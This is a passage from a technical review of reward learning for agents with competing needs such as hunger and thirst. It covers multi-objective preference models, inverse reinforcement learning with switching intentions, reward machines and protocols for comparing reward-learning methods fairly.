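| 0.25 | 1 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

In the second row, an operator who puts all the weight on the food component still gives drinks 37.5% of the weight. Varying the learned weights from one extreme to the other therefore covers only true weights between 0.375 and 0.625. In the earlier example, this sweep would find staying at the water and lingering there, but not shuttling, which needs a weight above 0.67 on hunger. The policies it finds are still on the Pareto front.

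Setting the sensitivity too low is worse. In the third row, the food component penalises drinking, so an agent trained on that component alone would avoid water as a goal in itself. Its policy might then not be on the front. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend setting the sensitivity at or above its highest plausible value.

With three or more needs, the components can also mix in infinitely many ways. Add warmth to food and water, and suppose one unit of each is worth (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The following values have the same sums and the same spreads, so they predict exactly the same answers:

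- a meal: (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- a drink: (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- a unit of warmth: (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

An operator who put all the weight on the first component would get an agent that avoided food. Equal weights remain safe because the sum of the components is always correct, and weights close to equal are safe too. For three needs, the paper also gives a bound on the damage from more extreme weights. If the chosen sensitivity is correct, even the worst weights give a policy that no other policy can beat on all three needs by more than a quarter of the largest range of any need. There is no comparable result for extreme weights with four or more needs.

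The paper illustrates the problem in a 5 by 5 gridworld with a simulated expert. The objectives were to reach a target in one corner, to reach the top row and, in some runs, to avoid obstacles. Each of ten runs used 5,000 comparisons of 20-step trajectories. With two objectives, the method recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With three objectives, the components for the target and the top row also included some of the penalty for obstacles, and the component for the top row also rewarded reaching the target.

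The test was favourable because the expert's answers came from the same model that the learner assumed, and the learner was given the correct sensitivity. The researchers also used the true rewards to match each learned component to its objective. They compared the rewards but trained no agents on them, so the effect of the leakage on behaviour is unknown.

### When nobody records the priorities

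Preference data sometimes come from people with different priorities but don't record who has which priorities. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to such data combines everyone's preferences by a rule that nobody chose. Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and co-authors that this rule is the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

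Suppose six people rank shuttling first, lingering second and staying at the water third, while four rank lingering first, staying second and shuttling third. If everyone compares every pair, shuttling wins 12 comparisons, lingering 14 and staying 4. A reward learned from these comparisons puts lingering first, although six of the ten people prefer shuttling to either alternative. Lingering may well be a good compromise, but the reward doesn't show that there were two groups.

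*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) produces a set of rewards. It starts with many candidates and filters them by lexicase selection, which treats each recorded preference as a separate test. The method puts the preferences in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one, then the survivors that do best on the next, and so on. Repeating this with new random orders gives different winners.

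In this invented example, two answers come from people who care about food and two from people who care about water, but the method's input doesn't identify which group gave each answer.

| Candidate reward | Food answer 1 | Food answer 2 | Water answer 1 | Water answer 2 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 37.5% |
| Water only | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 37.5% |
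| Balanced | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 25% |
| Poor | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% |

The first three candidates each get two answers right, so they have the same average accuracy, and a method that keeps only one would have to discard the other two. Lexicase selection keeps all three over repeated rounds. It never selects the poor candidate, because the water-only reward does at least as well on every answer and better on one.

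It also gives a small group some influence. If only one answer in ten came from someone who cared about water, that answer would still come first in a tenth of the rounds. But this also makes mistakes more harmful, since a wrong answer that comes first eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it. A bad reward can even count as Pareto-optimal if it is the only candidate that matches a wrong answer.

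The guarantee is relative to the starting set of candidate rewards, so if none of them accounts for thirst, none of the selected rewards will either. The selected rewards are also unlabeled, so someone has to work out afterwards which need each one serves.

### What the experimenter has to know in advance

All of these methods replace some of the work of writing a reward with knowledge about the needs or about the people answering.

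| Method | What the experimenter must know or supply |
|---|---|
| Separate questions | A list of the needs, and later a way to weigh them |
| LEMUR | Which teacher gave each answer; in its standard form, also the number of objectives and the weights behind each answer |
| PbMORL | The number of objectives and the weights behind each answer |
| Multi-objective Bradley-Terry | The number of objectives, and a sensitivity to conflict that isn't too low |
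| Lexicase selection | A starting set that already contains good rewards for each group |

The number of objectives is obvious in the gridworld, but elsewhere it can be hard to recover from the answers. Drago and colleagues point out that finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also assume that the experimenter already has a suitable list of features, such as how often the agent visits each square, and that each need's reward is a weighted sum of them. If thirst isn't among the features, no set of answers will produce a component for it.

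For an agent with two known needs, separate questions about each need are the easiest to answer, and the answers show directly which reward belongs to which need. Adding an "incomparable" option to an overall question shows where the person finds the trade-off difficult. Recording who gave each answer takes very little effort, and this information is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

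## Recovering needs from observed behaviour

An observer can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from an animal's behaviour. The observer usually sees where the animal goes but not whether it is hungry or thirsty, and the standard method fails without that information.

### Why a fixed reward averages the needs

Suppose an observer records only which way an agent turns each time it reaches a crossing with water on the left and food on the right. The agent is thirsty on 60% of its visits and hungry on the other 40%, and it turns towards what it needs 95% of the time.

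Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward. It usually also assumes a Boltzmann policy, which makes higher-value actions more likely, using the same formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to trajectories. The agent turns to the water on 59% of visits (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05). Under the best-fitting fixed reward, turning to the water is therefore worth ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 more than turning to the food.

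| Reward | Value of turning to water minus turning to food | Predicted turns to water |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.36 | 59%, whatever the agent needs |
| When thirsty | 2.94 | 95% |
| When hungry | −2.94 | 5% |

The fixed reward describes an agent that hardly cares which way it goes. An agent trained to maximise it would turn to the water on every visit, even when hungry. More observations don't help, because the observed agent still turns to the water on 59% of visits. The fitted reward also depends on how often the agent was thirsty. If that falls to 30% of visits, it favours food by 0.75, although the agent responds to each need exactly as before.

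Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal decision-maker normally has one best action in each state. Choices that look random may therefore come from someone who knows something the observer doesn't.

If the observer can record thirst, adding it to the state solves the problem. Otherwise, the order of the turns can still help distinguish a fixed reward from changing needs. Under a fixed reward, each turn is independent of the last, so the agent should repeat its previous turn on 52% of visits. If its active need changes from one visit to the next 72% of the time, it repeats its previous turn on only 32% of visits.

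### A module for each need

Rothkopf and Ballard proposed modular inverse reinforcement learning in 2013. It treats behaviour as the combined result of several modules, one for each need or task, and estimates each module's weight.

One reason to split the problem is its size. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* points out that the computation standard methods require grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A 4 by 4 grid with ten needs, each at one of ten levels, has 160 billion states. Ten modules that each track the agent's position and one need have 1,600 states in total.

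Suppose the observer can see whether each need is active at the crossing, and both can be active at once. While a need is active, its module adds its weight to the value of the turn that serves it. If the agent turns to the water 95% of the time when it is only thirsty, the thirst module has a weight of 2.94. If it turns to the water 73% of the time when it is both thirsty and hungry, the thirst weight exceeds the hunger weight by about 1, so the hunger module has a weight of about 1.94. The model then predicts that the agent will turn to the food about 87% of the time when it is only hungry, which the observer can check.

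The experimenter labels one module "thirst" before fitting, so the method estimates how much that module matters but doesn't test whether it represents thirst. If the modules can't detect the needs and respond only to places, their weights differ by 0.36 and the average reappears.

The usual test is to train an artificial agent on the estimated reward and compare its behaviour with the observed behaviour. A module that tracked the time since the last drink might pass this test as easily as one that tracked thirst.

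### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the weights change over time. The reward at location s and time t is

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each u is a goal map, which assigns a number to every location, and each α is the weight of that map at a given moment. A water map, for example, might have a high number at the water and zeros elsewhere. The method assumes that the weights change by a small random amount at each step. It alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

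Two weights can be high at once, so the method can represent an agent with two needs. But the weights depend on time, not on measured thirst, and all trajectories share the same weights at a given step. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, 48% of agents would still not be thirsty seven steps after a drink, and shared weights would average them with the thirsty agents.

The gridworld test avoided this difficulty because every simulated trajectory followed the same weights. Over 50 steps, water became less rewarding and home became more rewarding. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 trajectories and held out 40. In their plots, the recovered maps and weights closely match the true ones. Models with two and three maps predicted the held-out trajectories equally well, so prediction alone wasn't enough to identify the true number, which was two.

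They then analysed an existing experiment in which mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 nodes. Ten mice had restricted access to water outside the maze and could drink from a port inside it. Ten others had no restriction and no port.

For the thirsty group, the researchers selected 200 similar trajectories and recovered two maps, which they called "water" and "home". The reward for the water port started high, and the reward for home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other group, they recovered a home map and one they called "explore". In both groups, the method predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with fixed rewards.

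These results show that the mice's goals changed during a trip. Ashwood and her co-authors attribute the fall in the weight on water to satiation and fatigue, but they measured neither. The port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a thirsty mouse had a reason to leave after drinking.

The comparison between groups doesn't show whether thirst explains the difference, because the groups also differed in whether the maze contained water. Mice without a water port would show no attraction to its location, however thirsty they were. A better comparison would give both groups a port and let one group drink its fill beforehand.

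### Rewards that switch

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that an agent has one intention at a time, each with its own reward, and switches abruptly between them. The algorithm estimates how likely each intention is at every step, then refits each reward, weighting each step by the probability of the matching intention. It repeats both stages until the estimates stop changing much.

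Suppose the current estimates at the crossing match the true figures of 60% and 95%. A turn to the water, considered alone, then has a 97% chance (0.57/0.59) of coming from the thirsty intention. That turn counts almost fully toward the thirst reward and very little toward the hunger reward. The algorithm also uses earlier and later steps, because it learns how often one intention follows another.

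Zhu and colleagues tested this in a 5 by 5 gridworld. A simulated expert set out for a goal, but could give up and return to the start after hitting a barrier. A single fitted reward produced a policy that mixed both intentions and was closer to the goal-seeking one. With two rewards, the average inferred chance that the expert had given up closely followed the true figure over time. That average doesn't show whether the method identified when the expert gave up in each trajectory.

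Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, made the switching harder to predict by adding a hidden frustration counter. It rose by one at each barrier, and each rise added 15 percentage points to the chance of switching, up to a maximum of 90%. Their method, PRISM, estimates the current intention using a small neural network with a memory of earlier steps.

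The table gives the average gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both measured by the true reward for that intention. A smaller gap is better.

| Method | Number of rewards | Error when seeking the goal | Error when giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward method | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Multi-intention inverse Q-learning | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |

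Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions, but the single reward did better on the goal. The single reward captured the goal well but giving up poorly, as an average does when one need dominates the data. PRISM reduced the error for giving up by only 17%.

Of these simulations, this one is closest to a need that builds up unseen. In an example trajectory, PRISM's estimate of the intention followed the hidden counter. But the network could infer the counter from the barriers the expert had hit. Thirst in the Hungry-Thirsty domain returns at random, so past events can't predict its return exactly, and the observer has to infer it from the agent turning back.

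### When the reward depends on the previous step

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, which adds two kinds of memory. The chance of switching between rewards can depend on where the agent is, and the reward can depend on the agent's recent locations as well as its current one.

The test used a gridworld with a home reward and a water reward. The agent received water only once per visit, so arriving at the water and leaving it were rewarding but staying there was not. Each version of the model was scored on 200 generated trajectories of 500 steps by the correlation between true and recovered rewards, the prediction of held-out behaviour, and the accuracy with which it labelled steps as water-seeking or home-seeking.

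Only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately. The versions without location-dependent switching were less accurate at labelling the steps, and their results varied more. SWIRL also tolerated random changes to 30% of the states and actions in the training data. The test favoured the full model in one respect, because the simulated agent tended to switch at the water and at home, as that model allows.

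Ke and colleagues then divided the thirsty mice's movements into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and recovered three modes: water, home and explore. Visits to the port consistently came near the end of water segments, although the model wasn't given the port's location. This is good evidence that the water mode represents a trip to the port, but it doesn't show that the mode switches on when the mouse becomes thirsty.

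On the same mouse data, PRISM achieved a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out behaviour, against −0.73 for SWIRL. In natural logarithms per move, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 52% and 48% for the moves the mice actually made. But PRISM's network receives the current move as an input when it assigns the intention. If the test score uses that assignment, PRISM's prediction of each move is partly based on the move itself.

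Better prediction doesn't establish the number of needs either. PRISM's score on the mice rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions partly because the score rose more slowly after that and partly because the maze had two obvious events, drinking and going home. Zhu and colleagues chose two for the thirsty mice, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

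### Whether a recovered goal is a need

Zhu and colleagues called their two intentions "thirsty" and "tired", which are internal conditions of the mouse. The other researchers called similar patterns "water" and "home", which describe only where the mouse goes.

PRISM also divided demonstrations by a human-operated robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The first three are stages of a single task, so a switching method can find several intentions in an agent that pursues one goal.

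The Hungry-Thirsty domain has the same structure, since drinking there is only a means to eating. An observer who can't see thirst can't model how it blocks eating, so the trips to the water make sense only if the water itself is rewarding. A switching method would probably find a water goal and a food goal, even though the true reward doesn't depend on thirst.

Changing beliefs can also look like changing needs, as when an agent ignores a food source because it thinks there is no food left. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, infer a forager's beliefs and rewards together. Their simulated agent visits two boxes where food appears and disappears, with coloured lights as an unreliable clue. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step, but the agent assumes 0.2. They report recovering both the mistaken assumptions and the rewards. The same approach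 could help with the maze, where a mouse may leave the port because it has learned that the port won't refill for a while.

Brain measurements offer a check that doesn't rely on behaviour. In a separate experiment, mice wandered around an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. SWIRL's rewards for five modes had correlations of 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27 with the dopamine signal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 on data from the same experiment. Some of the recovered rewards therefore reflect brain activity, but dopamine responds to many kinds of reward, so these correlations can't show whether a mode represents hunger, thirst or something else.

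In a gridworld, the experimenter can hide thirst from the learner and compare the inferred intention with the true record. With food nine steps away, always guessing "not thirsty" would be right on about 58% of a travelling agent's steps, so a useful method has to beat that. The experimenter can then run a single-need test for thirst to check whether the inferred weight or probability of seeking water rises.

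### Inferring a memory along with the reward

Instead of hidden intentions, an observer can look for a rule that links past events to present rewards. A reward machine is such a rule. It has a few memory states, and each event produces a reward and may change the state. If an agent always needs food after drinking and water after eating, two states are enough:

| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
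|---|---|---|---|
| Water is due | Drinks | 1 | Food is due |
| Food is due | Eats | 1 | Water is due |

All other events give no reward and leave the state unchanged. The state serves as memory, with the same function as the deficits in a drive-reduction reward. It is easy to interpret because the table shows which events change what the agent seeks.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer these machines from behaviour alone. They score each candidate by multiplying how well it explains the expert's actions by a prior that favours simple machines. Their search starts from a random machine, changes it at random and sometimes accepts a worse machine to avoid getting stuck.

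The number of candidate machines grows quickly with the number of memory states. With three kinds of event and two possible rewards, there are 4,096 machines with two memory states, including some useless ones, and about 69 billion with four.

The method was tested in three gridworlds. In the first, an expert had to reach a charging station, but if it got wet, it had to dry itself with a towel first. Being wet is a hidden condition of the agent, like thirst. In the other two, the expert delivered coffee, with a choice of weak or strong in the third.

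| Task | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak or strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert sometimes made mistakes on purpose, while the learner maximised the inferred reward. These scores show that the inferred machines led to useful behaviour, but not that they matched the true machines or that a memory state corresponded to being wet.

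Topper and colleagues also gave the learner the correct number of memory states and the set of possible rewards. An observer of a real animal would have neither. Because events determine every change of memory state, a machine that reads only meals and drinks can't track thirst that returns at random.

### Experts with different priorities

Priorities may change over time within one agent, or stay fixed but differ between experts. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, which infers a vector reward for each expert and penalises differences between these vectors. The method therefore attributes as much of the difference in behaviour as possible to the experts' priorities.

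Suppose one expert's behaviour implies that a meal is worth 0.8 and a drink 0.2, while the other's implies the reverse. If both experts share the same vector reward and combine its components by a weighted sum, the one an observer infers depends on the priority weights the observer assigns to each expert.

| Weights assigned to the two experts | Learned value of a meal | Learned value of a drink |
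|---|---|---|
| 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 (correct) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 (too similar) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |

Both rows reproduce the two experts' values exactly, but with the wrong weights, the food component penalises drinking. The error appears only when someone chooses new priorities, as with the blended model in the LEMUR example. With weights of 0.9 on food and 0.1 on water, a drink should be worth 0.1, but the second row makes it worth −0.7.

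When demonstrations aren't labelled with the expert's priorities, Yang and his co-authors use a second neural network to predict those priorities. They report that the method approaches expert-level performance when every demonstration is labelled and remains competitive when labels are few or noisy. Matching the experts doesn't rule out the error in the second row, so a tester should also include an expert with known, extreme priorities, such as one who cares only about food, and keep that expert's demonstrations out of training.

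## Comparing methods fairly

A reward-learning method can win a comparison for reasons unrelated to how well it captures competing needs. Its reward may suit the algorithm that trains the agents, its questions may be more informative, or it may get more chances to succeed. If six policies are equally good on average and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the best of the six will score about 13 points above the average. Adikari and colleagues scored LEMUR by its best policy for each teacher, which gave it this kind of advantage over methods with a single policy.

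### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than another reward in the settings used to test it but worse over a wider range of settings. A setting is a combination of a learning algorithm, its parameters and an environment.

To measure overfitting, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards, using different discount factors and learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). In each setting, they ranked the rewards by how many meals the agents ate during training. They then trained agents on 107 rewards that experts had tried in the user study, using Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN (a variant of DQN). Every score was an average over ten agents.

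The table shows how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same formula as TAC. Without ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two settings put 53.5% of pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with 50% if the order were random.

| Rewards | Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
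| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

With 107 rewards, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction, so only the results for PPO and A2C clearly agree. This may be because both algorithms adjust a policy directly.

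Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since ten agents give only a rough average. A tester can find out how much by ranking the same rewards twice in the same setting with new random seeds. But noise doesn't explain all of it. Booth and her co-authors took the best reward for one setting and compared it there with the top three from another, training 1,000 agents on each reward. The setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

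Some differences also arise when the reward is valid. The reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) has no thirst penalty, so it favours travelling at any distance. In 1,000 runs, Q-learning agents trained on it averaged about 47 meals per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 but only six with 0.99, possibly because permanent hunger is worth −5 at the lower discount factor and −100 at the higher one, so estimates that start near zero take much longer to settle.

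Another reward, (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0), gave 46 meals per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. When the researchers repeated this test with 30 new runs, the averages were 28 with DDQN and 3 with A2C. They had picked the reward because its gap was so large, and extreme results usually shrink when a test is repeated. Anyone who selects the best of many learned rewards should therefore train new agents on it before publishing its score.

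The performance of one trained agent is a poor basis for ranking learned rewards. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. The best at 0.5 was (−1, −1, 0, 1). Both favour travelling, so ranking them by meals mostly shows which reward was easier to learn from in that setting.

The scale of a reward can affect how well an algorithm learns from it. One expert tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which gave 28 meals per episode in later tests with DDQN, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which gave 0.2. Both rewards favour travelling at every distance in the two grids, according to the travel-or-stay condition, but the submitted one is roughly 100 times larger, which probably didn't suit DDQN's fixed parameters. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts,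 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three algorithms.

Booth and her co-authors recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help train a particular algorithm. They also warn about experiments that test part of an algorithm by removing it. If someone tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may fall without it even if the part is useless.

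### Training a new agent from scratch

Many preference-based methods train the agent and the reward together, using clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent can behave well even if a new agent trained on the final reward would not learn the same behaviour.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them. They started with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and learned each reward from 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each one.

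Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. The paper shows the returns only as curves, so it is hard to say how much worse. McKinney and his co-authors suggest that after long training, nearly all the clips show good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy movement of a new agent. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, clips from an agent that already travels efficiently would rarely show a thirsty agent wandering in the wrong room.

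Their next test used a 20 by 20 grid divided into an inside and an outside half, with rewards for staying inside. They computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward, so poor policy training couldn't cause a failure. Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original agents had spent most of their time inside, and the network sometimes gave an outside square a higher reward than any inside square.

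Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so testing only those agents would have missed the improvement.

Longer training didn't make new agents worse in a 10 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. All the tests used simulated preferences and simple rewards, and McKinney and his co-authors caution that the remedies may not work at a larger scale.

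A later paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), gives partial support. It also trained new agents from scratch on frozen learned rewards. In a simulated walking task, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals, which the paper interprets as a sign that the rewards overfit the transitions in their training data. With a four-legged robot, the new agents did worse, equally well or better, depending on the reward model and the amount of feedback. A limited search found no closer replication.

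### A protocol for comparing methods

**A fair comparison gives every method the same feedback budget.** Asking the same number of questions doesn't always make the budgets equal. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five demonstrations ruled out more incorrect rewards than five comparisons, because each demonstration implies that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more. It is therefore better to measure the budget in people's time and to test several budgets.

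Experimenters also need to set clip length and training time in advance. With 300 questions per teacher, Adikari and her co-authors found that agents learned faster at first from clips shorter than 50 steps, but agents trained with 50-step clips overtook them after about 200,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that the shorter clips were better.

**A fair comparison gives every method the same information about the needs.** If one method receives the weights behind each answer or the identity of each teacher, the others should too. Every reward model should also have hunger and thirst among its inputs. If the answers are simulated, it helps to generate them in more than one way, for example from returns and from regret, because a method has an advantage when its assumptions match the simulator's.

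The choice of questions can matter as much as the learning method. Larian and colleagues compared random questions with questions selected to rule out as many incorrect rewards as possible. In 6 by 6 gridworlds with equal budgets, rewards learned from the selected questions led to optimal behaviour in every held-out layout, while those learned from random questions did substantially worse. But the selection procedure used the true reward, which an ordinary learner doesn't have. In another environment, random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether the agent touched lava, which made many of the comparisons uninformative. Random pairs could also rarely differ in thirst, and would then reveal little about how the reward depends on it.

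**Include baselines that show what success and neglect look like.**

| Baseline | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The true reward | How well agents can learn in this environment |
| One reward learned from everyone's pooled answers | Whether separating the needs or the teachers helps |
| The true reward with one need removed | What the scores look like when the agent neglects that need |
| Random actions | The lowest score worth reporting |

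If another method has six policies, the pooled reward should also get six. Removing a need from the true reward is informative only where both needs matter for their own sake, so this test is unsuitable for the standard Hungry-Thirsty domain.

**The experimenter should freeze each learned reward, then train new agents on it with several algorithms.** These should be of different kinds, such as PPO and DDQN rather than PPO and A2C. The experimenter should choose their parameters using the true reward and keep them the same for every method. The learned rewards also need a common scale, which McKinney and his co-authors achieved by giving each one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a small grid, the experimenter should also run value iteration. If the methods rank differently under different algorithms, the experimenter should report each ranking instead of averaging them.

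**A fair comparison holds out some layouts.** Larian and colleagues held out 10 of their 50. They also prove that even unlimited feedback from one layout can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, if food is always in the top-left corner, a reward for eating and a reward for eating in the top-left corner fit all the feedback equally well. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, the held-out layouts should include some with food and water in opposite corners.

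Researchers should report results for each need separately. Adikari and her co-authors put returns on a common scale, with 0 for a random agent and 1 for an agent trained on the true reward. Researchers can do the same for each need. The scale becomes unreliable if those two agents perform almost equally on a need, because scaling divides by the difference between their returns.

**Comparisons are fairer when researchers repeat the whole procedure and report the uncertainty.** Each of Larian and colleagues' ten repetitions generated new environments, a new split between training and held-out layouts, and new feedback. Training more agents on the same learned reward doesn't replace this. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 between learned rewards and 10 between agents trained on the same reward, the mean score has a standard error of 6.5 with ten rewards and five agents each, but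 3.2 with 50 rewards and one agent each.

Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If 5% of runs fail badly, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure. With 50 runs, the chance falls to 8%.

### When the best average comes from neglecting thirst

The table below shows invented scores for an environment where both needs matter and a thirsty agent can still eat. For each need, a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

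| Reward used for training | Food | Water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward with thirst removed | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Pooled single reward | 112 | 70 | 91 |
| Method A | 176 | 28 | **102** |
| Method B | 90 | 86 | 88 |

Method A has the best average score, higher than the true reward's. Its agent rarely goes to the water and spends the time eating instead, so its scores are close to those of the reward with thirst removed. Method B has the lowest average, but its learned reward is the only one that comes close to the true reward on both needs.

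The table doesn't show whether method B is better than the pooled reward. If each average has a standard error of 4 and the runs are independent, the difference of 3 between them has a standard error of 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a precise difference would not show which balance between food and water people prefer. If the experimenter knows the true reward, they can find out by also reporting each agent's return under that reward.

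### What published comparisons cover

A limited search found no published test comparing a single learned reward with separate learned rewards in a hunger-and-thirst environment, though existing comparisons cover parts of the question.

The closest test of reward learning is Adikari and colleagues' evaluation of LEMUR, which allowed the same number of questions for pooled and separate rewards. However, it used simulated machines instead of agents with needs. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* compared only ways of learning a single reward.

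*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared one reward with several in a gridworld with competing needs, but supplied the rewards instead of learning them. The agent had four internal levels that fell steadily, and it had to keep each one near a set point of 5. One version used a single DQN trained on the reduction in a combined drive. The other used four smaller networks, each trained on the drive for one need, and chose the action with the highest total value.

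The comparison was careful in some respects. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers used the discount factor that worked best for the single network. The separate networks reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no deliberate exploration, perhaps because each network's preferred actions led to places that the others' would not have.

The researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through a 30,000-step lifetime. The single network lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the separate networks kept them steady.

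The drive formula may explain much of this difference. The combined drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations raised to the fourth power, so one very large deviation dominates it. For example, a level of 20 is 15 away from its set point. If the other three levels are each 1 away from theirs, correcting one of them gives the single network a reward of about 0.002, compared with 0.32 if the level of 20 were instead at its set point. The separate network for the corrected need receives a reward of 1 in both cases.

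The single network therefore received less than a hundredth of its usual reward for the same improvement. A fairer test would train it on the sum of the four separate rewards, which doesn't have this problem.
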